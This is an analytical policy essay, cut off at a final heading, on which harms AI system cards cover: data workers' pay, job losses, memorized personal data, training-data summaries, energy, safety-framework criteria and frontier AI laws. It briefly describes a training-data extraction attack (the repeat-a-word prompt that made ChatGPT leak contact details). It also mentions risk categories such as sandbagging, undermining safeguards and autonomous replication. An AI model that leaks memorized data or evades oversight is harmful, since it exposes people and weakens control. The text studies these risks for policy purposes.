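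Outsiders can find individual cases. TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour labeling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for Sama, an OpenAI contractor. But outsiders can't build a complete account this way, because developers often hire through several layers of contractors, workers may not know which company will use their labels, and confidentiality agreements discourage them from talking. Researchers can survey the workers on a labeling platform, but only the developer and its contractors can connect those workers to a particular model.

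Payroll records would also leave out part of the harm, since a well-paid worker can still have nightmares. One nonprofit developer told Reuel and colleagues that people without technical training need ways to "translate their experiences" into evaluations. An independent body could, for example, survey workers anonymously and repeat the survey some months after the work ended.

### Whether a model can do a job, and whether anyone loses one

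Developers measure how well their models do paid work, and they use the results in marketing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the models as "A new standard for professional work". *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI's earlier launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

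OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests professional skill more directly. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was judged as good as the expert's or better. In the original version, the model received full instructions and had one attempt, whereas many jobs involve finding out what a client wants, correcting a plan halfway through and taking responsibility for mistakes.

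Even a perfect benchmark score would not show that anyone will lose a job. Suppose AI reduces the time needed to prepare a set of accounts by 30%. A firm with 100 accountants could do the same work with 70. But if lower prices brought in 43% more work, it would need all 100 again (70 × 1.43). The benchmark score would be the same in both cases. Job losses also depend on whether employers adopt the model, whether the law requires a human signature, and whether new tasks replace the old ones.

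No heading in the GPT-5.6 card mentions employment. The closest thing to a jobs test in current cards is the assessment of automated AI research, including Anthropic's threshold for replacing its own researchers. Anthropic tracks this because faster AI research could be dangerous. It has no similar threshold for accountants or translators.

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish economic research outside their cards. The Anthropic Economic Index, launched in February 2025, matches anonymized Claude conversations to a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. It separates automation, where the user hands over a task, from augmentation, where the user works on it with Claude. In the first report, augmentation accounted for 57% of conversations. In September 2025, OpenAI published a study of about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, which found that the share of messages unrelated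 to work had risen from 53% to 73% in a year.

These studies show what people do with a chatbot, which a test at release can't, but they don't measure what happens to employment. A translator who uses Claude for half her work counts as an active user, while one who lost her clients to Claude may not appear in the data. "Augmentation" can also reduce employment if five people can now do the work of ten.

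Researchers need employment records to measure displacement, and the findings so far are mixed. Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring in Canada, where hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Without a good comparison group, researchers can therefore mistake the effects of a weak economy for those of AI.

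No pre-release test could have settled this disagreement. But a developer could report, for each occupation, the share of realistic tasks the model completes to a professional standard, along with the cost and how much human correction was needed. Economists could then check whether hiring changed first in the occupations where the model had improved most. An overall score for "professional work" is much less useful for this.

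### Refusing to reveal personal data, and having memorized it

A model can harm someone's privacy by helping a user find or track them, or by repeating personal details that it memorized in training. Developers test mainly for the first. Anthropic runs multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance. It updated them for the Claude Sonnet 5 card to keep up with new tactics, and results later got worse with Opus 5.5. OpenAI's workplace simulations for GPT-6 Astra check whether an agent sends data where it shouldn't. The August 2025 card for GPT-5 also reported refusal test results for personal data, but personal data isn't among the eight categories in the GPT-5.6 card's main table of hard prompts.

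A model could refuse every request for a stranger's address and still have memorized thousands of addresses. Developers can test for this with an extraction test:

1. Take a random sample of passages from the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens of each passage (a token is a word or part of a word) and have it continue.
3. Count the passage as memorized if the next 50 tokens match the original, exactly or almost exactly.
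4. Search the memorized passages for names, phone numbers and other personal details.

Google included this kind of test in its March 2025 technical report on Gemma 3, a family of models that anyone can download. Google found that these models had a lower memorization rate than earlier ones, and it found no personal information in the memorized output.

Even a very low memorization rate can matter because training sets are so large. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Ten trillion tokens make 200 billion passages of 50 tokens each, so a memorization rate of one in 10,000 would mean 20 million memorized passages. If a developer tested 10,000 passages and found none memorized, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. Developers should therefore report the sample size of such tests. They should also test passages containing personal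 data separately, because these may be too rare to appear in a random sample.

The result also depends on the prompts. Refusal training can hide memorized text without removing it from the model. When researchers asked ChatGPT in 2023 to repeat a single word forever, it eventually stopped and produced passages of training data, some with people's contact details. But a test that supplies the first 50 tokens can overstate the danger, because an attacker who already has half of a private document may not need the rest. A good report would include both methods.

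There is no sign of an extraction test in the headings of current cards. No heading in the GPT-5.6 card or the first nine chapters of the GPT-6 Astra card mentions memorization, and neither the Fable 5.1 card nor the first 92 pages of Google's Gemini 4 Argon report has a privacy heading. A developer could still have reported a test under a broader heading. The survey by Reuel and colleagues suggests that such reporting was already rare, since none of the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025 scored anything for privacy.

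OpenAI says in the Astra card that it filters training data "to reduce personal information". It could measure the filter's effect by sampling documents and reporting how many contained phone numbers or medical details before and after filtering. Without such a figure, readers can't tell whether the filter removed most of the personal data or very little.

OpenAI and Anthropic may both train on users' conversations, subject to users' settings. On the EU form, OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with the model. It answered "Yes" to the next question, about its other services, and named ChatGPT and Codex. Someone who read only the first answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI doesn't train on chats. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include feedback, bug reports and data that users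 have agreed to share.

### What the training data contained

Authors and artists who want to know whether a model was trained on their work will find little in its system card. The GPT-5.6 card lists three broad sources: public internet data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers. Two months later, OpenAI shortened this to "diverse datasets" in the Astra card. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) had already criticized the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 cards for describing training data very briefly.

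The EU's public summary contains more. As Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain, the EU requires it partly so that people can exercise their copyright and data protection rights. These are the main disclosures in OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra and in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 23:

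| Subject | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each | Not applicable |
| Large public dataset named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Web crawler | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Period of crawling | About March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
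| Commercial licenses for content | "Other", with a description of partnerships | Yes |
| Other sources | Data made by OpenAI and vendors | "Acquired physical texts" |
| Crawled websites named | None | None |

Some of this is useful to website owners, who learn which crawlers to block. Both companies say they respect such instructions, although Anthropic adds "where appropriate". OpenAI also uses a US government list of piracy markets to help decide which sites to exclude. But blocking a crawler protects only the owner's own site, and the crawler may still find a photograph or article that someone else has copied to another site.

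Other answers are less informative than they seem. The top size range covers everything above 10 trillion tokens, so developers that used 11 trillion and 100 trillion would tick the same box. OpenAI's crawling period begins more than two years before the company existed, so GPTBot can't have collected all the data, and the form doesn't explain the date. Anthropic's "physical texts" are presumably printed books, but the form doesn't include titles, publishers or a count.

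The biggest omission is the list of websites. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU template requires developers to list the sites that supplied the most data. OpenAI and Anthropic instead described types of site, such as patent repositories and math sites. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the sites it crawled, and most had not said which version of Common Crawl they used. Naming the version would help rights holders, because Common Crawl publishes each version separately and people can look up whether it includes their pages.

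The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin graded 38 summaries and gave most of them a C for transparency and a C- or D for usefulness. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* also lists 20 models that the lab believed lacked a required summary, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. That count depends partly on how the lab reads the law, since one summary may cover several related models. OpenAI states that its Astra summary also applies to later releases "in the model lifecycle", and Google uses a single document for a whole family. The grades and the study by Blankvoort and colleagues come from largely the same team, so neither independently confirms the other. But anyone can check the finding about websites by opening the forms.

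The summaries are also hard to compare. The blogger Kieran Maynard notes that Google answered only three of the six questions about sources, so a blank doesn't mean "No". Open-source developers are the most transparent, according to members of the team behind the grades, writing in Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

A list of sources would show whose work a developer used, but not whether the model can reproduce it. To find out, developers could run the extraction test on books, song lyrics and news articles. Cooper and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 on models that anyone can download, and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. A card could report how many protected works the developer tested and the longest passage the model reproduced. These figures would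 not measure authors' lost income, because a model's text can compete with a writer's without copying it.

### Harms that appear only across many users or firms

Some harms depend on how many people or companies use the same system. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and a qualified person applies to five companies. If each company uses a different model and the errors are independent, the chance that all five wrongly reject the person is one in 100,000 (0.1^5). If all five use the same model and it judges the application the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. Each model's error rate is 10% in both cases, so a card that reports only that rate would not show the difference.

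A developer could measure part of this before release by testing whether its model makes the same mistakes as other leading models. To estimate the harm to applicants, researchers would also need to know which employers use which models and how much they rely on the results. No single developer has all of that information.

Loss of skills is easier to study with one model. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, Bastani and colleagues found that access to an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised mathematics practice scores by 48%. When the researchers took the chatbot away, those students did 17% worse on an exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. A developer could run a similar trial and report it in a card. Such a trial would not show what happens to a profession when its junior members stop doing the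 routine work they used to learn from, because that could take ten years and involve several companies' products.

Concentration of power is the hardest of these harms to connect to a single model because it depends on market shares, ownership of chips and data, government contracts, and how easily customers can switch to a competitor. Capability scores don't measure who benefits from a model's capabilities.

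OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that it can reserve the most sensitive cyber and biological abilities for "trusted defenders". That may prevent attacks, but it also lets a private company decide which hospitals, banks and governments get the strongest tools. The card could at least report how many organizations applied, how many OpenAI accepted and in which countries. A competition authority could then combine those figures with other developers'.

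## Whether threat models and ease of measurement explain the choice

Developers say their safety frameworks are meant for a small number of very severe risks, which would explain why weapons and hacking get thresholds while stereotyping and carbon emissions don't. Another explanation is that developers test whatever is easiest to test. The two explanations predict different gaps, so each can be checked against the coverage described so far.

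### How a risk gets into a safety framework

OpenAI has published the most explicit rules. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a capability, with thresholds and tests for every major release, only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
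- **Severe:** the harm could kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could have brought about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or no feasible remedy can prevent it.

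The fixed date in the "net new" test is useful because if OpenAI instead compared its models with whatever was on the market at the time, a risk could drop off the list as soon as competitors' models offered the same help.

A capability that fails a criterion can still become a "Research Category", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. The five Research Categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. None is a gradual harm to users or society. Persuasion, which OpenAI had previously tracked, did not become a Research Category.

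The criteria still appear to be in force. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May 2026, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). On September 1 it rated Astra under the framework, in a post that links to the April 2025 update, and its November card for GPT-6.2 has the same three tracked categories. In August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and on September 28 it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for safety arguments during training. The changes it described in August concern monitoring, alignment and security, so they seem unlikely to add other kinds of harm.

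Anthropic sets a higher bar but defines it less precisely. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, covers "catastrophic" risks, meaning the worst harms that advanced AI might cause. Its examples are threats to humanity's existence and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people. The policy has no checklist like OpenAI's, but it requires Anthropic to state in its periodic Risk Reports the criteria it used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess.

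When Google DeepMind introduced its framework in May 2024, it said that it looks for ways a model could cause severe harm and then works out the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in that harm. Google still used the resulting critical capability levels in its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon.

All three companies therefore look for model capabilities that lead to severe harm. This approach can miss harms involving energy and labor, because a model can use electricity or have been built by badly paid workers whatever its capabilities.

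### A biological weapon, emotional dependence and carbon emissions

OpenAI has not published a scorecard showing how individual harms fare against its criteria. The table gives a reading based on their wording.

| Criterion | Biological weapon | Emotional dependence | Carbon emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Arguable | Passes for the industry |
| Measurable | Passes, using indirect tests | Arguable | Fails, because emissions aren't a capability |
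| Severe | Passes | Arguable | Fails for a single model |
| Net new | Passes | Arguable | Fails |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes | Fails on the likeliest reading | Passes |

A biological weapon fits the criteria almost perfectly. OpenAI tests models on five stages of making one, from the idea to the release, and estimates that a highly dangerous new agent could kill millions. States made biological weapons long before 2021, so the outcome is "net new" only because OpenAI specifies that the attacker is a novice, who couldn't have made one then. It meets the measurement criterion least well, because OpenAI has to infer the danger from related tasks.

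Emotional dependence is much harder to judge. OpenAI's October 2025 estimate implied that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of it. If the chatbot caused grave harm to one in 600 of them, that would be 2,000 people, enough to count as "thousands". But nobody has established that rate, and OpenAI's benchmark measures whether replies break a policy, which may not closely track severe harm. The harm also isn't entirely new, since people were forming attachments to companion chatbots such as Replika before 2021, though far fewer people used them.

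The "instantaneous or irremediable" test is the clearest obstacle, because dependence builds up over months, and a developer can change the model while a user can recover. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the "outcome" is the dependence itself or a suicide that follows it. A suicide would meet the test because it is immediate and irreversible.

OpenAI tracks only frontier capabilities, which excludes carbon emissions regardless of how easy they are to measure. Training a useless model of the same size would have emitted just as much carbon. Emissions also aren't net new, since any other use of the same electricity would cause them too.

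The result on severity depends on whether one counts dollars or deaths. Meta estimated that training the largest Llama 3.1 model emitted 8,930 tons of greenhouse gases. At the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of $190 of damage per ton, that is about $1.7 million, and it would take nearly 118,000 such training runs to cause $200 billion in damage. Far fewer runs would cause 2,000 deaths. The economist R. Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that every 4,434 tons of carbon dioxide causes one extra death by the end of the century. At that rate, this run would cause two deaths, and about a thousand like it would cause 2,000.

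The International Energy Agency put emissions from the electricity used by all data centers at about 180 million tons a year in 2025. By the same estimates, each year of these emissions causes $34 billion in damage and eventually some 40,000 deaths. Much of that computing isn't AI, but the sector as a whole could meet OpenAI's threshold for deaths even though no single model comes close. Carbon also meets the last criterion better than dependence does, because the gas stays in the atmosphere for centuries and is very expensive to remove.

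### The case for putting severe harms first

The developers have a good argument for being selective. Testing time is short, with SecureBio having 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, and METR having ten business days with Opus 5.5. A threshold also requires more of a developer than a test does, because the developer must be ready to act on the result. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and said that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays".

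*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that developers need to find dangerous capabilities early enough to inform decisions about training, release and security. OpenAI says that its wider safety work covers many lesser harms, and that it set a high bar in the framework so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and wants to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused instead of expanding it "to address every obligation we face".

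The argument is stronger for harms that can't be undone. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot harms 100 people a week, and the developer would notice and fix it eight weeks after release. Testing for the flaw beforehand would spare 800 people. Now suppose another flaw has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000. Finding that flaw before release would save 1,000 lives on average, and fixing it after the attack would be too late for the victims. If the developer had time for only one test, it should choose the second.

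The same reasoning suggests that a system card should concentrate on things that depend on the particular model and could change the decision to release it. For example, after OpenAI found through cyber tests that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold, it significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking before release. By contrast, withholding a model wouldn't recover the electricity used to train it or the hours that data workers spent reading violent material.

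This is the best defense of the developers' priorities, but it doesn't fully justify them. Emotional dependence and memorized personal data both depend on the model, and a bad enough result on either could justify delaying a release. Scarce testing time is also a weak reason to leave out electricity use or what contractors pay their workers, because a developer that already has those figures needs almost no testing time to report them. Developers also apply the rule inconsistently. Anthropic spent 27 pages of its Fable 5.1 card on model welfare, and few of those findings seem likely to have changed the release.

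The example with two flaws also assumes that someone monitors for harm after release. If nobody noticed the chatbot's flaw for two years, it would harm 10,400 people instead of 800, and testing for it would become the better choice. A developer can reasonably put off testing for slow harms until after release only if it then measures them.

### When gradual harms add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh first posted in 2024, challenges the focus on sudden disasters. She distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a powerful AI causes the catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, none of which would look catastrophic alone, gradually weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes it to collapse. These harms include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance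 and economic disruption.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a related danger. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, so a test for misaligned behavior would not detect it.

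*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) examines six catastrophic risks, including environmental risk and gradual loss of control as well as cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It maps each one step by step from the initial hazard to the resulting harm. OpenAI calls a risk "plausible" if such a path can be drawn, so gradual harms are probably more likely to fail the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion than the plausibility one.

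Mowshowitz, who shares the developers' concern about extreme risks, objects to the criteria for a different reason. A threat must be specific, named and measurable, and must meet every test, so a danger that could kill millions would stay off the tracked list if nobody had worked out how to measure it. OpenAI can answer that Research Categories exist for such dangers, and four of the current five do concern AI systems that act on their own or evade oversight. That answer doesn't address gradual social harms, which are in neither the tracked list nor the Research Categories.

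A system card may be the wrong place to measure this danger, even if these critics are right about it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that runs through whole economies, and OpenAI could not have learned much about it from two weeks of tests on GPT-6.2. The critics' objection is more convincing for emotional dependence. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so changes to one model can affect more people than live in most countries. The harm may be slow, but the developer can trace it to its own product and act to reduce it.

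OpenAI's definition of severe harm refers to thousands of people but doesn't require that they all be hurt in one event. The definition it adopted for its legal duties, by contrast, counts deaths and damage from "a single incident". OpenAI could therefore track dependence without lowering its bar for severity if it relaxed the "instantaneous or irremediable" test for harms that affect very large numbers of users. It would still need evidence that dependence gravely harms thousands of people.

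### Do developers cover what is easy to measure?

Measurability is one of OpenAI's five criteria, but it could by itself explain which harms the cards cover. Developers may have chosen harms they knew how to measure and cited severity as a reason afterward. If so, the cards should mostly cover harms that are easy to measure.

Energy is the clearest evidence that ease of measurement doesn't explain the choice. A few numbers are enough to estimate the footprint of a training run. Loss of control is far harder to quantify, yet it gets some of the longest chapters in current cards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document on the company's legal duties, says its risk tiers for loss of control are still "exploratory", except those for self-improvement.

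Automated AI research is also increasingly difficult to measure. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out its threshold required judgments "more subjective than we would like". METR, an outside evaluator, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. By August, the problem also affected a stronger, unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic kept the threshold even though, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it was less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

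Cyberattacks are an exception in the opposite direction. Hacking is among the easiest severe risks to measure, and Anthropic measures it, but its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. The company based that omission on severity rather than ease of measurement. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it "odd, even now", though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone aren't catastrophic enough.

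OpenAI and Google face the same difficulty in measuring manipulation but have made different choices about it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to both manipulation and loss of control as exploratory, yet it sets out three tiers for loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier could do, and none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing a model beforehand, which may well be true of operations that reuse the same fake accounts. Google also called its manipulation threshold exploratory, but it runs experiments with human participants before release.

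A company can also make a harm measurable quickly when it wants to. OpenAI went from having no benchmark for emotional dependence to publishing scores in less than three months. In its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI explained that when its older tests for prohibited content became too easy, it built harder ones around cases its models were still getting wrong. A company that says it can't measure a harm may therefore mean only that nobody has built a test yet. However, OpenAI's new tests measure the quality of replies, and the effect of those replies on people over months is still mostly unknown.

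Ease of measurement matters when developers choose among severe risks. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to its Research Categories partly because it can't fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess". It also reasons that AI systems are probably strongest there and that faster AI research would bring the other dangers sooner.

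### No method, no agreed standard or no published figure

Ease of measurement only partly explains how system cards handle privacy and labor, but it explains their handling of energy even less well. "Hard to measure" can describe three different problems, each with its own solution.

No existing method can measure some harms by release day. These include job losses, the gradual loss of professional skills and some of the psychological effects of moderating violent material. It isn't fair to blame a developer for leaving such results out of a card, though it could fund studies that follow people for longer.

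In other cases there are several methods and no agreed standard. This is the main difficulty with privacy, because developers can test for memorized data in so many ways that two companies could publish rates no reader could compare. The energy used to answer a prompt has the same problem, as Google's two figures for the same Gemini prompt showed. Emotional dependence does too, since OpenAI and Anthropic grade replies against different policies. Missing standards make it important to describe the method carefully, but they are a weak reason to publish nothing. OpenAI published its own dependence scores without waiting for a standard.

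Finally, the developer may have a figure, or could easily get one, and *not publish it*. Training energy is one example, since EU law already requires developers of most new models sold in Europe to document a known or estimated figure. Much of the information on labor is another. The developer or a contractor will have records of hourly pay and the number of workers, though a developer that uses several layers of contractors might have to require disclosure in its contracts. The effect of the work on people's health is much harder to establish.

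A simple way to tell the three apart is to check whether another developer has published the figure. Meta reported chip-hours and emissions for Llama 4, and Google reported a memorization test for Gemma 3, so developers can't generally excuse omitting energy and privacy by saying that no method exists. Companies that omit these figures aren't necessarily hiding anything, because a company that rents its computers may have worse information about them than Meta has. Pay is harder to check this way, because Reuel and colleagues found nothing on data labor in the most recent release reports they surveyed.

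### How much each explanation accounts for

Two different questions need answering. One is why some harms have thresholds, and the other is why a card measures a harm at all.

Severity explains most of the thresholds. Weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research could plausibly lead to mass death or to a loss of control over events, while harms such as stereotyping and false statements could not. This is partly true by definition, because the companies wrote the criteria and then followed them. The criteria also leave the companies much discretion. OpenAI and Google both say they look for severe harm, but they disagree about manipulation. Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its main policy even though OpenAI rated two of its own models Critical for cyberattacks.

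Severity doesn't explain the rest of what the cards measure, such as hate speech, sycophantic replies to deluded users and the accidental deletion of files. None of these meets OpenAI's five criteria. Ease of measurement doesn't fully explain the choice either, as the example of energy shows. The cards better fit a narrower version of that idea, that developers measure harms they can test by giving the model prompts or simulated tasks and grading what it does.

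| Harm | Meets OpenAI's criteria | Testable by prompting the model | Usual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Partly | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Threshold at OpenAI and Google |
| Loss of control | Not yet | Partly | Measured; threshold at Anthropic |
| Manipulation | No | Partly | Varies by developer |
| Prohibited content and bias | No | Yes | Measured without a threshold |
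| Emotional dependence | No | Replies only | Measured by OpenAI |
| Memorized personal data | No | Yes | Seldom reported |
| Training energy | No | No | Seldom reported |
| Pay of data workers | No | No | Seldom reported |
| Job losses | No | No | Studied outside the cards |

The prompting explanation fits nine of these ten rows. The exact count means little because it depends on which harms were chosen, but the pattern makes sense. Safety teams already have software to run thousands of prompts and grade the answers automatically, so adding another set takes little extra work. Electricity and payroll figures come from other departments, and the teams writing the card may never see them.

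Memorized personal data is the exception. The developer has the model, training data and software needed to test for it, and the test mostly involves comparing text. The lack of standards may discourage developers from reporting a rate, but they publish many other results that nobody can compare. The omission of training energy and workers' pay is also only partly explained. Habit can explain why a safety team wouldn't think to include them, but not why a company would leave them out year after year when researchers have asked for them. The company also already has to give regulators an energy figure on request.

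## Whether law, liability and commercial interest explain the choice

A developer may leave out figures on energy or pay because no law requires it to publish them and they would make it look bad. The new laws on advanced AI focus on the same few dangers as the safety frameworks. But most of the frameworks are older than the laws, and developers publish many results that no law requires.

### What the laws require

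The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published that July, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must assess four risks for every such model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
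- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and concentration of power. Signatories must deal with such a risk only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale as other companies build on the model.

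Carbon emissions don't depend on what a model can do, so they probably fail the first of these tests, as they fail OpenAI's criteria. Emotional dependence is harder to classify. Transluce found that older models such as GPT-4o reinforced delusions more often than newer ones, so the danger may not be specific to the most advanced systems. But the code also treats the number of users as a source of risk, and ChatGPT has more than a billion.

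The public can't see how companies decide, because the full assessment goes to the EU's AI Office. According to the text of the code on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A developer could study dependence or privacy, conclude that it isn't a systemic risk, and mention none of this in the card.

California's law is narrower. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) specifies that the incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or a serious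 crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of these risks, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can include this summary in a system card. The law also requires some basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages, but nothing about bias, dependence, energy or labor.

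New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same definition and figures. Lawmakers replaced its original definition of severe harm with California's in an amendment signed in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts RAISE with most state AI laws, which deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Lawmakers have therefore addressed those harms, but left them out of the reports they require from frontier developers.

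Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that adds an annual audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check that they comply with the law and have adequate internal controls. The auditor will check whether a company followed its own framework but has no duty to consider whether the framework should cover more kinds of harm.

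The table compares these rules with current practice.

| Harm | EU code | California and New York | Usual coverage in cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Always assessed | Covered | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Always assessed | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Threshold at OpenAI and Google |
| Loss of control | Always assessed | Covered | Measured; threshold at Anthropic |
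| Manipulation | Always assessed | Not listed | Varies by developer |
| Bias | Example to consider | Not listed | Measured without a threshold |
| Emotional dependence | Under "public mental health" | Not listed | Measured by OpenAI |
| Privacy | Example to consider | Not listed | Memorization seldom reported |
| Energy and carbon | Under "the environment" | Not listed | Seldom reported |
| Pay of data workers | Not listed | Not listed | Seldom reported |

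The laws match the cards' thresholds fairly well but not the rest of their contents. Developers measure bias and prohibited content although no American frontier law requires it. California's definition covers hacking only when a model attacks on its own, but developers also test whether a model could help a human attacker.

### Which came first

The first safety framework appeared in September 2023, two years before California enacted SB 53. By the time the EU published its code in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had frameworks covering weapons and automated AI research. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry practice, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has nearly the same sentence. The laws therefore can't have caused the original choice of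 risks. Lawmakers partly copied what the companies were already doing and made it compulsory.

Government pressure could still have played a part, because companies often act early hoping to avoid stricter rules. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and governments organized the Seoul summit where the sixteen companies promised frameworks.

The best evidence that a law has changed what developers measure concerns manipulation. Anthropic put its manipulation thresholds in the document it wrote to comply with the EU code and California's law, and it now reports simulated influence campaigns in its cards. Google added its own threshold about ten weeks after the EU published the code. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, because Google was already studying manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework three months before the code was published and has not restored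 it, so the code leaves companies considerable freedom.

The laws may also discourage companies from adding harms to their frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and prohibits materially misleading statements about whether it does, so a company that covers more harms takes on more legally binding commitments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), fines under the Illinois law can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic keep a separate document for their legal duties, which lets them limit what they promise regulators without narrowing their other safety work.

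### How a test can help or hurt a company in court

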